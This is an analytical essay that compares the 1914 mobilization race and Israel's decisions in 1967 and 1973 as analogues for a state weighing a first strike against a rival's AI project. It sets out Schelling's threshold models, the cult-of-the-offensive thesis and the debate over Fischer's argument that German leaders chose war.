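# Mobilization races and preemption in 1914, 1967 and 1973 as analogues for AI crises

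## Three crises and the terms used to compare them

Governments have sometimes gone to war because they feared what a rival was about to do or become. A government might similarly fear that a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project would soon give that rival lasting dominance, and it would then have to decide whether to attack or sabotage the project first. No war has been fought over AI, so the available evidence on such decisions comes from older crises.

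In July 1914 the European powers mobilized against one another and were at war within days. In June 1967 Israel feared an Egyptian attack and struck first. In October 1973 Israel learned about ten hours ahead that Egypt and Syria would attack, but chose not to strike first.

### July 1914

*July Crisis 1914*, Annika Mombauer's entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, dates the crisis from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo to Britain's declaration of war five weeks later.

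- 28 June: Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie.
- 5 July: An envoy from Vienna came to Berlin to ask what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia. Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support even if war with Russia followed, a promise that historians call the "blank cheque".
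- 7 July: Ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war with Serbia by way of an ultimatum. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, dissented.
- 23 July: Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer.
- 25 July: Serbia accepted almost all of the demands. The Austro-Hungarian minister left Belgrade anyway, as his instructions required.
- 26 July: Russia began its Period Preparatory to War, a legal state that allowed many military preparations before any order to mobilize.
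- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and shelled Belgrade.
- 30 July: Tsar Nicholas II ordered the general mobilization of the Russian army.
- 1 August: Germany declared war on Russia, and two days later on France.
- 4 August: German troops invaded neutral Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

Until 23 July the crisis was handled almost entirely in Vienna and Berlin. The decision-makers in Vienna were Emperor Franz Joseph, his foreign minister Leopold von Berchtold and the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, who had demanded mobilization against Serbia the day after the murder. In Berlin they were the Kaiser, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke. The other governments had to react to a plan that Vienna and Berlin had kept from them. In St Petersburg, the Tsar and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov,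 had to decide how to respond. President Raymond Poincaré of France was sailing home from Russia and did not land until 29 July. Vienna had timed the ultimatum with his voyage in mind. In London the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, could make no promises because the cabinet remained divided until Germany invaded Belgium.

The war lasted until November 1918 and ended in the defeat of Germany and Austria-Hungary. By then the monarchies of Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany had all fallen.

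### June 1967

Israel fought Egypt in 1956 and then withdrew from the Sinai, the Egyptian desert peninsula that borders Israel. In return it got a United Nations peacekeeping force on the border and an American pledge to treat any new closure of the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, as grounds for self-defence. In May 1967 Egypt expelled the force and closed the straits.

- 13 May: The Soviet Union warned Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. The report was false, and Tal (2009), in *The Six Day War*, finds no substantiated explanation of why Moscow sent it.
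- 14 May: Egyptian forces began to cross the Suez Canal into the Sinai.
- 18 May: President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt ordered the UN force to leave.
- 22–23 May: Overnight, Nasser announced the closing of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.
- 26 May: President Lyndon Johnson told Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, that Israel must not be the one to start the fighting.
- 28 May: The Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, told Johnson that Israel would go on waiting. His ministers had split evenly over whether to attack at once.
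- 30 May: Jordan signed a defence agreement with Egypt.
- 1 June: Public pressure made Moshe Dayan, a former general, minister of defence in Eshkol's place.
- 5 June: At about 7 a.m. some 200 aircraft, nearly the whole Israeli air force, took off for Egypt. Within three hours they had destroyed the Egyptian air force, most of it on the ground.

Nasser decided for Egypt, and Eshkol and his cabinet decided for Israel under steady pressure from the generals and the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin. Tal describes Johnson's position as close to a right of veto over Israel's decision, and Israel went to war only once its leaders believed they had his tacit consent.

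The fighting ended with a ceasefire on 10 June. Israel then held the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Syria's Golan Heights. No peace settlement followed, and the lost territory became the cause of the next war.

### October 1973

For Israel's leaders, the third crisis, in 1973, lasted hours. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* reconstructs the day from minutes, telegrams and a journal kept by the prime minister's bureau.

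- Night of 5–6 October: In London, Zvi Zamir, the head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, met a highly placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan. Marwan told him that Egypt and Syria would attack together the next evening, and put the chance at 99 per cent. The remaining one per cent was for a change of mind by Egypt's president.
- 03:50: Prime Minister Golda Meir's military secretary woke her with the news.
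- 08:05: Meir met her defence minister, still Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar. Elazar wanted a large call-up of reserves and a first strike from the air. Dayan wanted a small call-up and no strike. Meir gave Elazar his call-up. She formally postponed the question of a strike, which in practice meant no.
- 10:15: She promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first.
- 12:00: The full cabinet met, expecting war at 18:00.
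- 14:00: Sirens interrupted the meeting. Egypt and Syria had attacked four hours earlier than expected, with about 100,000 Egyptian troops at the Suez Canal and 35,000 Syrian troops on the Golan Heights.

President Anwar Sadat made the decision to go to war for Egypt, and President Hafez al-Assad made it for Syria. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, dates Sadat's basic decision to October 1972, a year before the attack. Sadat intended a limited war for a restricted aim, while Assad expected a larger one. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ran American policy because domestic scandals took up much of President Richard Nixon's attention.

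Israel lost ground and about 2,200 soldiers, but its forces recovered. By late October they had crossed the canal, trapped an Egyptian army and come within striking range of Damascus. The United States and the Soviet Union, working through the United Nations, forced a ceasefire, and by January 1974 Egypt and Israel had agreed to separate their armies.

### The terms

Much of the argument over these crises turns on a handful of words, and politicians have used the first two loosely.

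Preemption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. Karl Mueller and colleagues treat Israel's attack of 5 June 1967 as the archetype in *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research institute RAND for the US Air Force. They add that such attacks are quite rare. Whether Egypt was really about to attack in 1967 is contested, but the definition depends only on what the attacker believes.

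A state wages preventive war when it attacks a rival that is not about to attack, because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Berchtold argued for this to the ministers in Vienna on 7 July 1914, saying that the logical course was "to get in advance of our foes" while Austria-Hungary still could. Leaders in Berlin feared Russia, whose army and railways were growing so fast that German generals doubted they could still beat it in a few years.

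RAND places preemptive and preventive attacks on a continuum, but the distinction matters because international law generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually does not accept a preventive one. Governments therefore have a reason to call a preventive attack preemptive. The 2002 US National Security Strategy, for example, applied "preemption" to threats that were not yet imminent. An attack on an AI project because of what the project might allow a rival to do years later would be preventive in the sense used here, even if the attacker called it preemptive.

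Mobilization means calling up reservists and moving an army to its war positions. It is general if it covers the whole army and partial if it covers only some districts. On 25 July 1914 Russia's leaders agreed on a partial mobilization of four districts if needed, but the order of 30 July was for general mobilization. Mobilization and attack are separate acts, though the events of 1914 make them easy to confuse. In 1967 Israel called up 80,000 reservists and kept them waiting while the cabinet argued, which the country could not sustain for long. In 1973 Meir ordered a call-up and rejected a strike on the same morning.

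First-mover advantage is how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first. It doesn't compare striking first with peace, so even a large advantage is no argument for war against an enemy that wasn't going to attack. Leaders' beliefs about the advantage can also be wrong. On the morning of 6 October 1973, according to the minutes reported in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Elazar told the meeting that a first strike would be a "huge advantage" and would save many lives. He may have been right, but nobody can check because the strike never took place. In 1967, when Israel did strike first, the advantage was clear within three hours.

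The last term, crisis stability, is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It was low in June 1967. Israeli doctrine held that the country was too narrow to absorb a surprise attack, its war plan depended on surprising the Egyptians, and Rabin warned ministers that the chance of surprise was shrinking as they waited. By 1973 Israel had the Sinai as a buffer, and RAND attributes Israel's restraint partly to greater confidence that it could absorb a first strike. Israel's incentive to strike first had weakened, but Sadat attacked anyway. He wanted to break a diplomatic stalemate, not forestall an Israeli attack, and a more stable military balance might well not have stopped him. Crisis stability reduces the incentive to strike before the other side does, but states can still go to war for other reasons.

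### Why compare 1967 with 1973

*Decisions in Crisis* (Brecher and Geist, 1980) compares Israel's choices in 1967 and 1973. Israel faced Egypt and Syria both times, but struck first only in 1967. *Crisis Decisions Making in Israel* (McKenzie-Smith, 1976) describes preemptive attack as an institutionalized part of Israeli military doctrine by 1973, so the decision not to strike first that year was a deliberate departure from it.

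Several of the same people took part in the Israeli decisions of 1967 and 1973. Dayan was defence minister in both June 1967 and October 1973. Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, two ministers who had supported a rapid strike in 1967, attended the 08:05 meeting on 6 October 1973. Elazar, who asked for a preemptive strike that day, had commanded Israel's northern front in 1967 and had pressed for an attack on Syria then too. It is therefore hard to attribute the different outcomes to cautious people replacing bold ones, although the prime minister had changed and she made the final decision.

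Israel had a much clearer warning of attack in 1973 than in 1967. In 1967 its leaders had to guess at Nasser's intentions, and as late as 22 May Rabin told the cabinet that the Egyptian deployment looked defensive. In 1973 they had a warning that named the day of the attack and odds of 99 to 1 that it would come. Yet Israel struck first in 1967 and waited in 1973, the opposite of what we would expect if the decision to strike first depended only on how sure a state was of being attacked.

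Comparing 1967 with 1973 is not a controlled experiment. Israel's borders had moved, it had three weeks to think in 1967 but only about ten hours in 1973, and the people making decisions in 1973 remembered 1967. Both crises also involved few powers. The comparison therefore needs 1914 as well, when several great powers had to guess one another's next step and each had allies to keep.

### The rival readings

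The oldest disagreement about 1914 is over whether governments chose the war. One school holds that a race to move first carried them into a general war that most of them did not want. Another holds that some governments chose war, or at least chose to risk it. 1914-1918-online is closer to the second view and puts the heavier responsibility on Vienna and Berlin, but it notes that Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* assigns responsibility to every major actor.

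The dispute over 1967 is about whether Israel had to strike. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, calls the strike the only actual case of preemption that seems clearly right. New Politics' *Looking Back June 1967 Middle East War* argues that the strike was unnecessary because Israeli and American officials who understood the military position expected Israel to win anyway. The puzzles of 1973 are why Israel held back and why Egypt, the weaker side, attacked.

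These disagreements recur over how each side interpreted the other's preparations, who pushed for speed, what each side lost by waiting, what leaders expected their allies to do, and whether messages between leaders helped. People disagree over the same issues when they debate whether a standoff over AI projects would resemble these crises. Those who doubt the comparison argue that an AI project has no reservists to call up and that its progress may be much harder to see than tanks crossing a canal.

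## The view that a race to move first can start an unwanted war

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War had been "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives. Every continental power had a huge conscript army that depended on railways to reach the frontier. Staff officers had spent years coordinating the trains, and they could neither improvise a different schedule in a week nor halt the trains halfway without throwing the army into confusion. Taylor hinted at a lesson for the nuclear age in *War by Time-Table* (1969), where he wrote that "the deterrent failed to deter".

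Timetables might explain why a mobilization is hard to stop, but not why a government that prefers peace would hurry to start one.

### The fear of being struck first

The best-known account of how a race to move first can start an unwanted war comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s. He pictured a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the householder may fire because he thinks the burglar is about to, the burglar can work this out, and the householder can work out that he has. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether two rational players could end up in a war this way, as each side's small fear increases the other's. Schelling's first answer is less alarming than the story, and a numerical example makes it easier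 to follow.

Take one government in a crisis that must either strike now or wait. Let P be the value it puts on peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first, with P the highest of the three and S normally the lowest. Let p be the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival will strike. Striking is worth F. Waiting is worth P if the rival holds off and S if it doesn't, which averages out at (1 − p)P + pS. So striking pays when

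p > (P − F) / (P − S)

The numerator is what the government loses by attacking a rival that would have left it alone, and the denominator is how much worse off it would be if struck first than at peace.

Suppose P is 100, F is 70 and S is 20. The threshold is then 30/80, or 0.375. This government much prefers peace to any war, but it will still attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 0.375.

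Now suppose the government would lose an ally's support by striking first. Subtracting this penalty, A, from F gives the new value of striking first. If A is 30, that value is only 40 and the threshold doubles to 0.75. If A is 60, the value is 10, which is worse than being struck, so waiting is better even if the government is certain that an attack is coming.

| Situation | P | F (after any penalty) | S | Striking pays if p exceeds |
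|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 70 | 20 | 0.375 |
| Ally's support lost, A = 30 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Ally's support lost, A = 60 | 100 | 10 | 20 | never pays |
| Better able to absorb a blow | 100 | 70 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Less able to absorb a blow | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gloomier about the future | 80 | 70 | 20 | 0.17 |

The danger arises when two such governments face each other. Suppose each puts the chance of attack at 0.2. Waiting is then worth 84 and striking 70, so both wait. Then one calls up some reservists as a precaution. The other can't tell this from the first step of an attack, so it raises its estimate to 0.4, which lowers the value of waiting to 68. Although neither government's goals have changed, the second now strikes, or perhaps it calls up its own reservists, which forces the first to recalculate.

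Fortifications make a first blow less damaging, which raises S for the side that builds them and lets it wait longer. Massing an army on the border is more dangerous because it lowers S for the neighbour, who then has reason to strike at a smaller risk of attack. Schelling discussed this in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that in 1914 a country prepared for war with the same steps it would have taken to start one, so its neighbours had to consider both possibilities. If Europe's countries had been islands separated by a hundred miles of rough water, he argued, the weapons of 1914 would have favoured the country invaded, and even an aggressor would have had to provoke its enemy into invading first.

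The model treats a government as one person who knows what every outcome is worth. It also allows only two choices, though real governments can mobilize and wait, negotiate, or disperse their forces so that a surprise attack would achieve less. Finally, it assigns a strike the same value, F, whether the rival is unprepared or minutes from attacking, which overstates the value of striking a rival that is about to attack.

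The result is sensitive to P, the value of peace, which the model holds fixed as though peace today would last. A government that expects to be much weaker in a few years will value peace less, and if P falls from 100 to 80, the threshold falls from 0.375 to about 0.17. A decision that looks purely preemptive can therefore be partly preventive. If F is higher than P, the government will attack even when it sees no danger of being attacked, so the war is not unwanted.

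Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, models the problem with two players. Each gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking alone, −0.5 for being attacked and 0 if both attack. Each also has some chance, known to both, of attacking when it makes no sense to, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 0.2 for both players, the expected payoff is 0.64 for waiting and 0.4 for attacking, so both choose to wait. If it is 0.8, the expected payoff is 0.04 for waiting and 0.1 for attacking, so both attack. When the chance is below 0.5 for both players, their fears don't multiply, because each can see that the other has no reason to attack. When it is above 0.5 for either player, both attack at once.

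Calculation alone doesn't produce the spiral of fear in Schelling's burglar example when both players know the odds. In one version, Schelling restores the spiral by assuming that people are more likely to fire the more frightened they are, so each player's fear feeds the other's. Later in the same chapter, he also produces it with rational players by having them rely on warning systems that can raise false alarms. Those who apply the view to 1914 therefore have to show that the decision-makers were frightened or poorly informed. It is easy to believe they were poorly informed, since no government in July 1914 knew how likely another was to attack.

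Schelling showed that, contrary to military instinct, a player can gain by giving up some of his ability to surprise his rival, provided the rival can see him do it. The rival then knows that the player is less tempted to attack, and so has less reason to attack him.

### The cult of the offensive

The threshold depends on beliefs about F and S, which may have been badly wrong in 1914. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that machine guns, barbed wire, repeating rifles and railways had given defence a large advantage over attack, but that Europeans convinced themselves of the opposite. Every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared that his army no longer knew any law but the offensive.

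Ferdinand Foch, another French general, used arithmetic to argue that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everybody fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch's arithmetic is correct, but he left out that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders are in a trench.

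If attack is that strong, a small advantage in numbers wins a lot of territory, and a head start of a day or two is worth having. Van Evera argues that the temptation to move first depends on three things: how far a state can mobilize or attack in secret, how much this would shift the ratio of forces, and how much ground the shift would win or save. If any is missing, no state gains by hurrying. Faith in the offensive made the third seem larger than it was. Van Evera also blames that faith for expansionist policies, dread of future shifts in power, the habitual use of faits accomplis, and heavy secrecy.

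Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, blames this mistake by professional soldiers on biases that come with running an army. Armies tend to like offensive plans because they let a general staff script the campaign in advance and leave little room for diplomats. Before 1914, weak civilian control let armies adopt such plans. Knowledge Should Be Free's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), a reader's notes on Snyder's 1984 article, gives a fuller version of his argument.

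The details differed by country. The German general staff planned alone. French officers were quarreling with politicians who wanted shorter military service, and they adopted an offensive strategy because everybody agreed that short-service conscripts were fit only to defend. In Russia, some generals wanted to attack Germany and others Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the power to choose between them, so the army planned to attack both with too few men for either.

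The error was perhaps more forgivable than Van Evera allows. One objection in the notes is that the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, often cited to show the power of defence, showed if anything that massed infantry could take entrenched positions. Snyder would reply that the planners had better evidence from their own war games. General Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up the German war plan, had run games in which the French stopped his attack by moving troops by rail.

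### The German war plan

German planners expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, because they assumed that France would attack as soon as Germany was fighting in the east. They also thought that delay would help their enemies. Germany could mobilize faster, but Russia had far more men and would eventually bring them to the front.

Schlieffen, chief of staff from 1891, decided to attack France first. The French army was within reach and would be ready sooner, while Russia would need weeks to deploy fully. The border with France was short and easy to defend, so most of the German army would go around it through neutral Belgium. It would overrun Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, surround Paris, and then move east by rail to fight the Russians.

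Forty years of railway building had made such a plan thinkable. A double track could carry 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 by 1914, according to figures Derrick takes from the historian Martin van Creveld. French and Belgian observers noticed very long platforms going up in quiet villages on the German side of the border.

The German advance depended on the railway junction at Liège, a fortified Belgian city. The Germans had to capture its tunnels and bridges intact, which they could do only by surprise, before the Belgians prepared their defences. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, therefore planned to send special units of the standing army into Belgium and Luxembourg right after the mobilization order, long before the rest of the army had assembled. According to Van Evera, the general staff guarded the Liège plan so closely that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg didn't know of it, and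 possibly the Kaiser didn't either.

For Germany, then, mobilizing meant attacking. Van Evera writes that Germany had no pure mobilization plan. Russia's war plans were also offensive, but they didn't require an immediate attack on mobilization, so a mobilized Russian army could wait on its own soil while diplomats negotiated. Russian mobilization still upset the German plan, because every day of Russian preparation used up some of the time in which Germany meant to beat France.

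Van Evera thinks the plan was disastrous but not stupid. If attack had been as strong as its planners believed, risking everything on a quick victory in the west would have been prudent, and waiting behind fortifications would have meant slow defeat. Schlieffen's staff had an alternative in the late plans of the elder Moltke, chief of staff from 1857 to 1888 and uncle of the Moltke of 1914. Those plans called for defending in the west and making a limited attack in the east. Van Evera argues that a flexible eastern plan like this might have kept the war in Eastern Europe.

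### The orders of 29 July to 1 August

By 29 July Russia was making preparations short of mobilization. That day it answered Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia by ordering a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone, and it announced the order openly, including to Germany. Russian ministers wanted to back up their warnings over Serbia and keep pace with Austrian preparations without threatening Germany. Germany warned them the same day that it would respond to even a partial mobilization by mobilizing itself.

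Russian generals had a different complaint. They told the ministers they had no plan for partial mobilization, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that general mobilization couldn't follow for some time. As Schelling explains, full mobilization might be a sensible precaution against a German attack, but it would threaten Germany and might bring on German mobilization. Partial mobilization would avoid that threat but leave Russia open to a German attack. The Tsar approved general mobilization on the evening of the 29th, cancelled it that night, and gave the final order at about six in the evening on the 30th.

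Russian leaders hoped to keep the mobilization order secret. Rumours reached Berlin late on 30 July, and reliable confirmation came at 11:45 the next morning. In St Petersburg, the German ambassador amazed officials at the foreign ministry by bringing in one of the red posters that called up the reservists. At one in the afternoon on 31 July, Germany ordered preliminary measures, then sent ultimatums to Russia and France. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization the same day.

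France and Germany ordered general mobilization on the afternoon of 1 August 1914, and Germany declared war on Russia that evening. German troops were in Luxembourg by the next day.

The chain looks like a race, and some historians describe it as one. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, writes of a "manic compulsion of having to preempt others" that drove every military leader to press for the next step. Austria-Hungary had its own deadline. Its chief of staff, Conrad, had said he must know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight, because until then he could still stop or reroute the trains without losing much time.

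Van Evera estimates how long a lead a government could have gained by moving first. Adversaries detected signs of most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days, so the longest possible lead was about two to four days. Leaders at the time talked as if a lead of one to three days would matter, so a head start looked both possible and worth having.

The German decision was preemptive only in a loose sense. Russian mobilization was steadily reducing what Germany could gain by striking first, and German leaders acted while they thought they still had the advantage. This motive did not require them to believe that Russia would invade that week. Van Evera uses "preemption" more broadly, to cover a state that mobilizes because it fears the other side will mobilize first. On his reading, Russia's mobilization was preemptive, and the Russian and French mobilizations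 then gave Germany a reason to attack before its position got worse. The strike on Liège was preemptive in another sense, because Germany aimed to get there before the Belgians were ready.

### How much of 1914 the race explains

Van Evera concludes only that the 1914 war was "in some modest measure preemptive". He bases this on five moves: the Russian preparations, the partial and then the general Russian mobilization, the early French measures and the attack on Liège. Governments tried to hide all of them except the partial mobilization, and this secrecy is hard to explain unless they saw some advantage in a head start.

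Leaders also gave up the initiative at times. France delayed general mobilization, and 1914-1918-online adds that it pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border so that no accident could make France look like the aggressor to Britain. French leaders behaved as if the penalty A was large, accepting some loss of time and ground rather than risking the loss of British support.

Snyder is more sceptical about the race, though he shares Van Evera's view of the offensive. According to the notes on his article, he thinks that no army really believed a two-day lead would win the war. Armies placed their assembly areas and railheads well back from the frontier so that a surprise attack couldn't overrun them, and they didn't all rush to mobilize when they learned of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. He makes a partial exception for Russia, whose leaders worried less about attacking first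 than about a sudden German blow against France. His evidence is hard to dismiss because it is about what armies did, whereas much of Van Evera's is about what generals said while pressing ministers for an order. But armies can protect themselves against surprise and still want a few days' lead, so Snyder's point weakens the race argument but doesn't refute it.

Taylor's argument about timetables holds up least well. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, notes that scholars have challenged the older idea of an inadvertent war driven by mobilization schedules. Van Evera finds that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before anybody in Berlin knew of the general one. If so, war would have come even if Russia had been able to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. The timetables also reflected the planners' beliefs. Staffs that trusted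 in defence would have drawn up plans for one frontier at a time and would have been less afraid of a bungled mobilization. Derrick suggests that the railways may have been only a catalyst and the alliances the cause.

Schelling saw that danger can also make people careful. A canoe may be safer than a rowboat, he wrote, if it makes its passengers more cautious. But people have to know about the danger, and in July 1914 the German chancellor was apparently among those who did not know about the plan to seize Liège.

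The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell raised a more general difficulty by treating war as a failure of bargaining. War is costly, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. A first-mover advantage leaves fewer such settlements, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate them all.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side, so both do at least as well by dividing the territory if each gets at least 40. Now suppose that whoever strikes first wins 55 per cent of the time. Striking first is worth 45, so neither side will accept less, and the range of acceptable shares narrows from 40–60 to 45–55. The range disappears only if the first striker's chance of winning is above 60 per cent, because the gap in value between striking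 first and being struck first is then bigger than the combined cost of the war.

A narrow range of acceptable deals is still dangerous because governments have to find one, perhaps in hours, while each has a reason to bluff about what it would accept. But unless the advantage of moving first was enormous, or leaders believed it was, some bargains were still available in July 1914, and the race alone can't explain why governments didn't take one. They may have misjudged one another or doubted that the other side would keep its word.

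One side may also not have wanted a bargain. Van Evera, though he emphasizes the offensive, thinks German leaders probably preferred a war against France and Russia to the existing peace, as long as Austria-Hungary fought beside them, Britain stayed out and the German public believed the cause was just. For leaders with those preferences, F was already higher than P, so they didn't need to fear an attack to want a war.

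## The view that governments chose war in 1914

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted a European war and used the murder at Sarajevo to start one. His books *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969) set off a bitter dispute among German historians, which his side seemed to win. Imanuel Geiss, one of his followers, wrote in 1972 that nobody could still deny Germany's "predominant part" in the outbreak of the war. But by 2014 the historian R. J. W. Evans was calling the thesis "almost dead".

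Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree in *New Light on 1914?* about how much of Fischer's work is still valid. But the view that governments chose war in 1914 doesn't depend on most of that work, and a more modest version of the view is stronger.

### Fischer's case

Fischer thought that Germany had decided on war at a meeting between the Kaiser and his generals and admirals on 8 December 1912, but had postponed it. The generals were sure they could win quickly, but only for a few more years, because Russia and France were arming. In his view, the German government therefore pushed Austria-Hungary in July 1914 into a step that Russia could not accept, and planned to blame Russia for the war that followed. It wanted to make Germany a world power, and the German ruling class also hoped that a war would ease social tensions at home.

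The main source for the 1912 meeting is the diary of one of the admirals present, Georg von Müller. John Röhl, the historian who discovered the evidence, defends its importance in *Beginning the Great War*, a debate among Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014). Just before the meeting, Britain had warned Berlin that it would probably not stay out of a general war that grew from an Austrian attack on Serbia. Moltke wanted war "the sooner the better", while Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for another year and a half, by which time the navy would have widened the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal for its largest battleships. Müller complained in his diary that Moltke had not drawn the logical conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum that would start the war with right on Germany's side. The editor of the published diary left out that complaint, which made Müller seem to dismiss the whole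 meeting.

The war began about a year and a half after the December 1912 meeting, but few historians now believe that those present decided on war. Thomas Otte points out that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wasn't there and mocked the meeting afterwards. No systematic preparation for war followed, and Germany failed to coordinate with Austria-Hungary even in July 1914. Otte concludes that the Germans had no plan at all. Röhl replies that Bethmann had been pressing the Kaiser since early November 1912 to support Austria-Hungary in a major war over Serbia. This is good evidence that Bethmann would risk a great war, but it doesn't show that anybody had decided to start one. In 1988 Fischer denied ever claiming that the war was planned at the meeting, although *War of Illusions* plainly made that claim.

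Marc Trachtenberg, a historian at the University of California, checked Fischer's footnotes and found several that don't support the text. On 18 July 1914, for example, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London. In Fischer's paraphrase, Jagow said that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that this was the best moment for it. Jagow actually wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years, would therefore want to avoid war now, and might let Austria-Hungary deal with Serbia alone. The letter is evidence that he was gambling on Russia staying out. Stephen Schuker, replying in the same forum, thinks Trachtenberg greatly exaggerates the faults and that most of Fischer's readings are convincing.

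The more modest case requires only that Germany's leaders risked war when a crisis came because they preferred a war in 1914 to the one they expected later. It doesn't require a plan dating from 1912.

### The fear of Russia in 1917

The political scientist Jack Levy considers the growth of Russian military power the most fundamental change in Europe in the decade before the war. In his contribution to the debate with Mulligan and colleagues, he writes that Russia's "Great Programme" of army reform would have enlarged the army by 40 per cent and the officer corps by 29 per cent by 1917. Russia was also extending its railways in Poland, which would let its army reach the German border sooner, and Germany's war plan depended on the Russians arriving slowly. Serbia had grown in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, so Austria-Hungary would have to send more troops south to face it.

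In the summer of 1914 Germany could still field a slightly larger army than Russia. Russian general staff estimates cited by Pavlov, a historian at St Petersburg State University, put the fully mobilized German army at about 3.7 million men and the Russian army at about 3.5 million. But German leaders doubted they could keep up. Their army law of 1913 had helped prompt longer military service in France and the Great Programme in Russia. When Moltke asked for a further expansion, the war ministry refused because of the cost. Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, calculates that Germany was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence. The country could have afforded more, but its political institutions made the money hard to raise.

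A small change to the model of striking first shows how such a fear could lead to war when nobody is about to attack. Let P again be the value of peace, W the value of a war now and L the value of the same war a few years later. Let q be the chance that the war will come anyway. Waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qL, so fighting now pays when

q > (P − W) / (P − L)

If P is 100, W is 50 and L is 20, the threshold is 50/80, or 0.625. If a government is sure war will come, q is 1, and it only has to decide whether it would rather fight now or later. According to 1914-1918-online, all the great-power governments feared that a major war was inevitable at some point, which made this reasoning especially dangerous.

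Moltke told Jagow in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he wouldn't know how to deal with them. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war" and said the soldiers' warnings had strongly influenced him. He had also seen a chance of winning without fighting. If Russia backed down, or France refused to support Russia, their alliance might break apart.

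Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would attack them, so they were fighting a hypothetical threat. Robert Jervis, who introduces the forum, thinks the fear does not look unreasonable, though better policies might have dealt with it. Whether or not the fear was reasonable, German leaders believed it, which is enough to answer the narrower question of their motive.

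Keir Lieber, in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), used newer research on German planning to argue that Germany's leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and expected it to be long and bloody. If so, a mistaken faith in quick attacks explains less than Van Evera thinks.

Some of the evidence for this pessimism comes from Moltke, who predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and would exhaust Germany even if it won. Later studies by his general staff found that the goal of surrounding and destroying the French army was unachievable. On 28 July 1914 he warned Bethmann of a war that would ruin the civilization of most of Europe for decades. Van Evera quotes Bethmann as expecting a "brief storm", but in April 1913 Bethmann told parliament that a world war would bring misery beyond anyone's imagination.

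The German historian Stig Förster finds this hard to explain, because a government that expected a long war should have either prepared for one or avoided it, and Germany did neither. Germany's conduct looks less strange if its leaders thought their chances were poor in 1914 but would be hopeless by 1917.

### Why Russia did not wait

If Russia's relative power was growing, it should have given way in 1914 and waited until it was stronger. Levy and William Mulligan examined why it didn't in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017).

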